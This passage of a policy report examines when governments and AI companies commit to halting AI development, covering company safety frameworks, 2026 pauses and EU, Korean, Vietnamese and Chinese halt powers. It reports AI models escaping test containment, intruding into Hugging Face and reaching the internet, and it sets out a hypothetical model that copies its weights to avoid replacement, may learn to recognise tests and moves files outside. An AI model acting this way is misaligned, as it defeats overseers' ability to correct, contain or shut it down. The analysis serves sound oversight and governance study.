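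In September 2024, a United Nations advisory body of government, industry and academic experts published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments and an exchange for technical standards. The experts considered an international AI agency but did not propose one at that stage. They wrote that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not say how serious the risks would have to become or who would decide.

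The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up the 40-member scientific panel. Its annual reports are to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and its work excludes military uses of AI. The panel can tell governments that a risk is growing, but recommending a halt to development would fall outside its mandate.

| Report | Does it recommend stopping? | On what trigger? | What assurance of alignment? |
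|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | No halt for general AI; human approval for nuclear use | None for general AI | Testing, monitoring and research |
| UK government, 2021 | No | None | Government assessment of long-term risks |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Yes, above a legal limit on training | Amount of computing power | Evidence of safety before the limit rises |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | No | None; stronger institution if risks grow | Shared scientific assessment and standards |
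| California working group, 2025 | No | None; thresholds decide who has extra duties | Disclosure and outside testing |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Makes no policy recommendations | None | Reviews methods and their limits |

### Why most panels stop short of a halt

Uncertainty is one reason monitoring and testing are attractive. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments that act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait, a serious risk may arrive before they are ready. Monitoring and testing are useful whether the danger proves large or small, and a government can abandon them more easily than it can make up for years of lost research.

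But monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can deceive its testers. If officials have not discussed in advance what such a finding would mean, they will have to decide while the developer is pressing to release the model. The 2025 edition of the international report described two ways to ease the dilemma. Some risk management frameworks require specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Either approach could include a halt without requiring proof today that a catastrophe is coming.

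Another reason the California group began with disclosure was the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had internal evidence of harm that the public and lawmakers did not see. AI developers likewise know more than outsiders about how their models behave. Without this evidence, a government may stop the wrong model or not learn that it should stop one. This is a reason for disclosure to come before any halt, but it does not show that disclosure is enough.

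NSCAI was more concerned about delay. The commissioners wrote in their draft that delaying AI adoption would leave the next generation of Americans to face modern adversaries with outdated tools. They also warned against rushing, because an unreliable system could destroy public confidence. Another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, took the competitive argument much further in November 2024. Its top recommendation was a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI.

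Competition can also be an argument for restraint. NSCAI itself warned that competition could push states to field untested weapons and leave people less time to oversee them. Gladstone AI expected a limit on training to ease the race between developers, because it would apply to all of them. A US law would not bind developers in China, so the plan proposed tighter controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips. These controls might slow foreign developers but would not commit them to stopping.

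## What did companies promise governments, and have they stopped?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. The companies choose the limits themselves, and their published policies differ widely on when they would stop work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work on safety grounds, but mostly for reasons that their written halt clauses do not cover.

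### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China).

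The halt promise is in the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs. Companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that its residual risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds.

Each company defines its own thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated it. The company should explain how it chose them, give examples of situations it would not tolerate, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Governments can therefore advise on thresholds but cannot impose or veto them.

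The company then judges whether its model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It should consider results from outside evaluators, but again only "as appropriate". There is no separate restart condition, but the rule on residual risk implies that work can resume once the company believes its safeguards have brought the risk back below the threshold.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. On a generous reading, a company that published its reasons could weaken its halt clause and still comply. The White House accord on AI of 29 September 2026 contains no halt clause.

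### Twelve policies, with different gaps

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. By December of that year, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Six of the original signatories were not among the twelve: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

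METR recorded which policies contain conditions for halting deployment and which contain conditions for halting development. Its two lists overlap only in part.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

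Amazon, Naver, xAI and Cohere signed the Seoul text, which covers development. If METR's reading is right, the companies' published policies commit them to less than they promised by signing it.

Meta's clause is among the plainest. Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. But the threshold is narrow, because it depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. A model that offered no more help than a rival's might not count.

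Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, bases its Frontier Safety Framework on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. METR examined version 3.0, in which the levels cover deliberate misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Including misalignment matters because a policy limited to misuse could overlook a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

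### How firm are the promises?

METR noted whether a policy had a halt clause, but not how strong the clause was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

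In their view, a good halt clause uses two measurements fixed in advance, one of how dangerous a model has become and one of how well the safeguards work. When the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they can. Suppose a company decides that once a model can guide a beginner through making a known virus, its filters must block 99.9% of expert attempts to get around them. If the filters block only 97%, outsiders can see that the company should pause.

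No company came close to this standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers treat the commitment to pause as part of risk analysis and evaluation, where the median was 17%. The best existing practices in that area would together score 39%, the lowest such figure among the four areas they graded.

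Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This weakens even firm promises, because outsiders cannot tell when they should take effect. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then fall across the industry, with each company using the others to justify its own risk.

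The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. A careless company with a detailed policy might outscore a cautious one with a short policy. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding about vague language is easier to check than the percentages, since anyone can read the clauses.

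### OpenAI's clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has some of the most direct halt language. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of these areas, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

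The Critical level is high:

- In biology and chemistry, a model would have to enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.
- In cybersecurity, it would have to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.
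- In self-improvement, it would have to fully automate AI research. One sign would be a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Read literally, the halt clause only requires OpenAI to have "specified" suitable safeguards before it resumes development, not to have implemented them. OpenAI probably has to implement them anyway, because the framework also requires safeguards during a Critical model's development.

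If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This could shorten a halt by lowering the standard OpenAI has to meet.

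Misalignment does not trigger the halt clause in OpenAI's framework, which lists the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research. OpenAI would have to consider such behaviour when judging the safeguards for a High or Critical model, but would not have to stop because of the behaviour alone. A model could therefore break out of its test environment without triggering the clause, as long as its measured abilities stayed below Critical.

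### How Anthropic's pause came to depend on competitors

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

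Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous ability, rather than rely on a fixed list of tests. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict.

The main change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

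- It had been hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
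- Some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026, effective from 8 July) that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

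Anthropic still has two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. The first applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

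Neither commitment applies if even one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be strongest. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has done little to make its model safe. Anthropic could continue without breaking its policy, because it has no significant lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections.

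The definition of "highly capable" limits the commitments further. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has reached double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research. A model that could help with a new biological weapon would not meet the definition for that reason alone. Anthropic has separate plans to protect such models from misuse, but the commitments to delay do not cover them.

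In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The February change was still substantial, because Anthropic previously had to revise its policy to escape a required pause, whereas the policy now does not require a pause when a careless competitor is close.

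Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether work goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

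### The pauses of 2026

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each job | New security controls |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Different for each job; many still paused on 18 August | A move to more secure systems |
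| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The incident and the Astra finding | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The incident and the Astra finding | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | 11 days | Stronger containment |
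| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

According to Perez, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some safety experts thought that OpenAI's halt clause might already apply, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). Whether it did depended on judgements that the framework leaves to OpenAI, such as whether the attack was new in kind and whether Hugging Face was protected well enough to count as a "hardened" target.

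OpenAI's first announcement under the clause concerned a different model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the measures announced on 18 August as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

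This came closer than any other 2026 stop to a written halt clause in operation, but the halt was only partial. OpenAI let some Astra training and evaluation continue because that work met its new security requirements. The company could argue that it had only a possible Critical finding, or that it had now specified the safeguards the clause demanded. A stricter reader could reply that "halt further development" means all development, and that a company unable to rule out the danger should act as though it were real. The clause does not specify whether a suspected Critical finding is enough to require a halt.

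OpenAI also said in its April 2025 framework that it would update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. That version was still in use when the Astra finding came, and OpenAI announced its plan to revise it only afterwards.

One of the new rules is a small halt provision. OpenAI now monitors training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule therefore calls for a pause when the teams are unsure, which neither NIST's halt sentence nor the Seoul commitments clearly require. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

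The slowdown did not delay Astra's release for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. That was about five weeks after the company said it could not rule out Critical abilities. The safeguards might have been quick to build, or OpenAI might have accepted more risk than it would have without competitors.

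That August, shortly before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Whether a developer pauses depends heavily on its assessment of its own work. The two companies had different models and evidence, so their decisions do not show which was more cautious.

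On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different episode, but TechSpot notes that OpenAI's incident report attributes it to the escape. According to TechSpot's headline, OpenAI's kill switch also failed. If so, OpenAI could not rely on the mechanism it had built to stop a model, even when it decided to stop one.

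This pause was broader than the August one because it stopped evaluations as well as training. It was unrelated to any capability threshold. OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour and a failure of containment, which the Preparedness Framework does not list as reasons to halt. No clause required OpenAI to pause, so it could have carried on.

OpenAI linked the return to training with stronger containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The company now trains frontier models in an offline environment, and it used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These tests provide evidence about whether the environment can hold a model, but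 little about whether the model would try to leave. OpenAI could therefore resume training with a misaligned model if it believed the containment was strong enough.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei considered six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

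By that description, Anthropic did not have the clear lead that would trigger its first commitment to delay. It paused anyway, which suggests that the company is willing to stop even when its policy doesn't require it. But because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could choose its length and decide what improvement was enough. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until it had improved its filters against misuse.

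## Which laws outside the United States can force a stop?

Perez found seven binding stop requirements in his October 2026 survey of forty AI instruments, six of them from outside the United States. The six are in the European Union's AI Act, two South Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and Vietnam's AI law. The seventh is in a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU's rules define a class of large-scale risks from the most advanced models and give a public body the power to take such a model off the market.

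Perez counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a developer to build in the means to halt. The halt could apply to a running system or a service that depends on one. He left out measures against a single user, such as suspending an account, because the system keeps running for everyone else. He also left out bans on particular outputs, such as deepfakes, and older laws on activities that now involve AI. For example, he excluded Texas's power to suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle because it is in the state's transport code. The survey therefore understates how often an authority can halt some kind of AI product. It is a better guide to general-purpose models, which few of these older laws cover.

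The total of forty includes thirteen very similar American state laws on companion chatbots and at least ten voluntary texts, such as company policies, that could not contain a binding requirement. If the chatbot laws counted as one, the result would be seven in 28. Perez does not claim to have covered every country. He notes that Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom, among others, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and that Japan's 2025 act contains no power to halt.

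### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from the products companies build with them. Its strictest rules for models concern systemic risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

The legal definition of systemic risk is looser, because it would cover a catastrophe but could also cover much smaller harms. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

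The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these rules. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

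The power to stop a model is in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider:

- comply with the act's basic duties for general-purpose models
- reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

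The article requires an evaluation only for a request to reduce a risk. Read literally, it would let the Commission seek a recall, its strongest measure, on weaker evidence than it needs to request a smaller change, such as a better filter. A court would probably expect stronger evidence, since a recall based on weak evidence would be hard to defend as necessary and appropriate. But the Commission doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, or wait for one to begin.

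Although the article uses the word "request", companies have a strong reason to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a noncompliant provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that expected to earn much more than that from the model might still be tempted to refuse.

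Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to supply within the EU. They would not stop a company from training the model further or using it internally, and customers outside the EU could keep their access. The Commission might argue that pausing training counts as a way of reducing a systemic risk, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether it does.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), a year after companies' own duties began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

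On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. In November, the Commission was still asking questions about safety incidents, this time of OpenAI and Anthropic, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

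Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The chairs of the safety code had called for a safety unit of 100. The office also depends on companies for information about incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from the public.

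### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can meet their duties under the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is optional. A company that does not sign it can show compliance another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The code's halt provision is in the chapter on safety and security. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory decides in advance how it will judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must then add a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and people getting around the safeguards.

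Under Measure 4.2, if the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Measure 4.2 also covers development, although these steps might suggest that the code is concerned only with the market, and Perez lists the model's market availability as the measure's only target. The measure's opening sentence says that signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. An unacceptable risk should therefore stop development even if the company has no plan to release the model soon. The company can still work on safeguards during the stop, because the measure requires it to. NIST's halt sentence leaves no room for this work and, read literally,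 would stop testing too.

The code's halt on development is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. The code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but during training a company can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing. If those points are far apart, a model could develop a dangerous ability between them. The company also decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must use outside evaluators in most cases, but they cannot veto its decision.

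The code is more specific about alignment than most of the company policies METR compared. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code gives misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes, and signatories must include these in their assessments.

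By the time it releases a model, the company must also give the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. This makes it harder to argue after an incident that nobody could have known what the warning signs were. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model.

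### From a worrying test to a recall

Suppose an American developer that has signed the code is halfway through training a model. At a checkpoint the developer chose in advance, a quick test shows that the model tries to copy its own weights to another server when it learns that staff plan to replace it. The developer compares this result with its risk tiers and decides that the risk of losing control is unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it must put ordinary development on hold.

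Staff add monitoring and retrain the model, which then passes the same test. It may have become safer, or it may have learned to recognise the test. The developer widens its safety margin to allow for this, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and finishes training. Outside evaluators find nothing worse. In its report to the AI Office, the developer writes that its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold if the model tried to copy itself outside a test. It puts the model on sale.

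Three months later, a customer discovers that an agent running on the model has moved files to an outside server, possibly including some that would help it run elsewhere. Under the code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer files its report on time, blames a badly configured account, concludes that the risk is still acceptable and keeps selling the model.

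The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send the office a reasoned alert under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The office can then request documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Testing could take weeks, since under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The model stays on sale in the meantime unless the developer withdraws it.

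The evaluators find that the model sometimes tries to copy itself. The office may now open a structured dialogue with the developer under Article 93. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter (ai-act-law.eu). The developer offers only a new filter, which the Commission considers inadequate, so it requests a recall.

The developer withdraws the model from European customers but continues to sell it elsewhere. This complies with the request, and the Commission could have fined the developer for refusing. Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue and no condition for bringing a recalled model back. Under the code, the developer would repeat its own assessment and could return the model to the market once it judged the risks acceptable. If the Commission disagreed, it could make another request.

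A developer that took the test result more seriously could have avoided this by stopping during training. The Commission can correct a poor decision only after release, when a model that has copied itself to outside servers may be impossible to recall.

### The stop button for high-risk systems

The AI Act's best-known halt provision is its "stop" button, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that sort job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a human overseer can halt it "in a safe state", a term the act does not define. Switching off may be enough for software that recommends which applicants to interview, but an agent that has already placed orders or changed records could leave a task half-finished if switched off.

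Other articles cover the decision to stop. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk. Article 79 lets a national authority require corrective action or a recall within no more than 15 working days, and the authority can impose restrictions itself if the operator fails to act. Under Article 82, an authority can require action when a high-risk system complies with the law but still presents a risk.

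These articles cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a catastrophic risk would qualify, though there is no separate trigger for one. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so being powerful is not enough to put a frontier model in that category.

Perez criticises how the act divides responsibility. No public authority can press the stop button in Article 14. The organisation using a system has to notice the danger, but it monitors the system against the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model. If another company puts its name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it, that company takes over the provider's duties, even though the original developer may be better able to stop the system. The act specifies who must inform whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

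The requirement for a stop button and the duty to suspend do not yet bind anyone. The 2026 amendment to the act postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to 高. National enforcement was also slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

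The amendment did not change the Commission's power over general-purpose models, so the EU can already recall a frontier model. Its rules for stopping a particular hiring tool, however, do not apply until December 2027.

### Korea, Vietnam, China and the Council of Europe

The other texts say much less about advanced models, and most allow a stop only when harm is imminent or another rule has been broken.

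| Text | Who can act | Trigger | Is catastrophic risk a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Only once the harm is imminent |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of the act's duties | No |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm | Not by name |
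| China, generative AI measures, 2023 | Provider or regulators | Illegal content or a breach of the rules | No |
| China, human-like AI measures, 2026 | Provider or regulators | A major security threat or a breach of the rules | Not by name |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers and operators, voluntarily | Guidance on a range of risks | It discusses loss of control but compels no halt |
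| Council of Europe convention | Each member country | Uses that conflict with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No |

Korea has the most direct power over a running system. Under Article 60 of its 2020 informatization act, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown". The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. The agency does not have to show that the company broke a rule.

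The power may be hard to use, however. Under this article, the minister can recommend but not require that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency could order a shutdown that the company has no ready way to carry out. Perez doubts that the power could work in an actual emergency, because it is spread across the central government and has no dedicated institution to exercise it. The power also covers only imminent harm, so an agency would struggle to justify a shutdown if a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon but nobody was known to be trying.

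Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. It requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life and to assign people to oversee high-impact AI. If an investigation finds that a company has broken these rules, the minister can order it to "cease or correct the violation" and fine it if it does not. A company that had assigned no one to oversee its high-impact AI might have to stop offering the system until it did. The minister could not use this power to stop a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. The act allows the government to fund research into how the older law's emergency shutdown could work.

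Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment, whether or not the company has failed to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he surveyed.

Vietnam can suspend or end the operation of a system that was already running when the law took effect if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if there has been no incident. This power lasts only for the period those systems have to comply with the law, which is 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere. A new frontier model would fall under the incident rule instead, so the state may have to wait until something has gone wrong before stopping it.

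Perez counts the Korean shutdown power and this temporary Vietnamese one as the only risk triggers in his survey that do not depend on the company's judgement. The EU's Article 93 arguably qualifies too, because the Commission decides when a recall is necessary.

China's binding rules mainly control information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. A model that produced banned political content could trigger these rules more easily than one that could help someone attack a power grid.

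The 2026 measures on human-like AI cover services such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" in its service must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the relevant records. The translated text does not define this term, so it could include a catastrophic threat. The rules would not cover a coding agent or an unreleased model. The maximum fine for a breach that harms people's lives or health is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), which is little for a large developer, so an order to stop the service would matter far more.

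China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee helped produce in September 2025, is closer to the debate over frontier AI. It discusses the possible loss of human control over advanced systems and the misuse of AI to make weapons, and it recommends keeping humans able to intervene. But the framework is guidance and does not empower any authority to order a halt. Perez's survey omits it but covers separate ethics and safety guidelines from May 2026, which call for human control and emergency intervention and are also not binding.

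Of these texts, only the 2024 convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, mentions a moratorium. Under Article 16, each country that joins must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI if it considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A country could assess the need, decide there was none and still comply.

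Perez lists the convention as having no halt provision, which is fair if such a provision must require someone to stop something. Unlike the national laws above, though, the clause obliges governments to consider stopping a whole class of uses. It would be a poor fit for catastrophic risk from a frontier model because it covers how people use AI, not whether a developer should train a more capable system.

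### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Legal powers matter only if someone uses them. To study how often harmful AI systems are stopped, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Removing cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

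The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and what could have stopped it. Their answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on what could have. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had set beforehand and judged some of the hardest cases himself.

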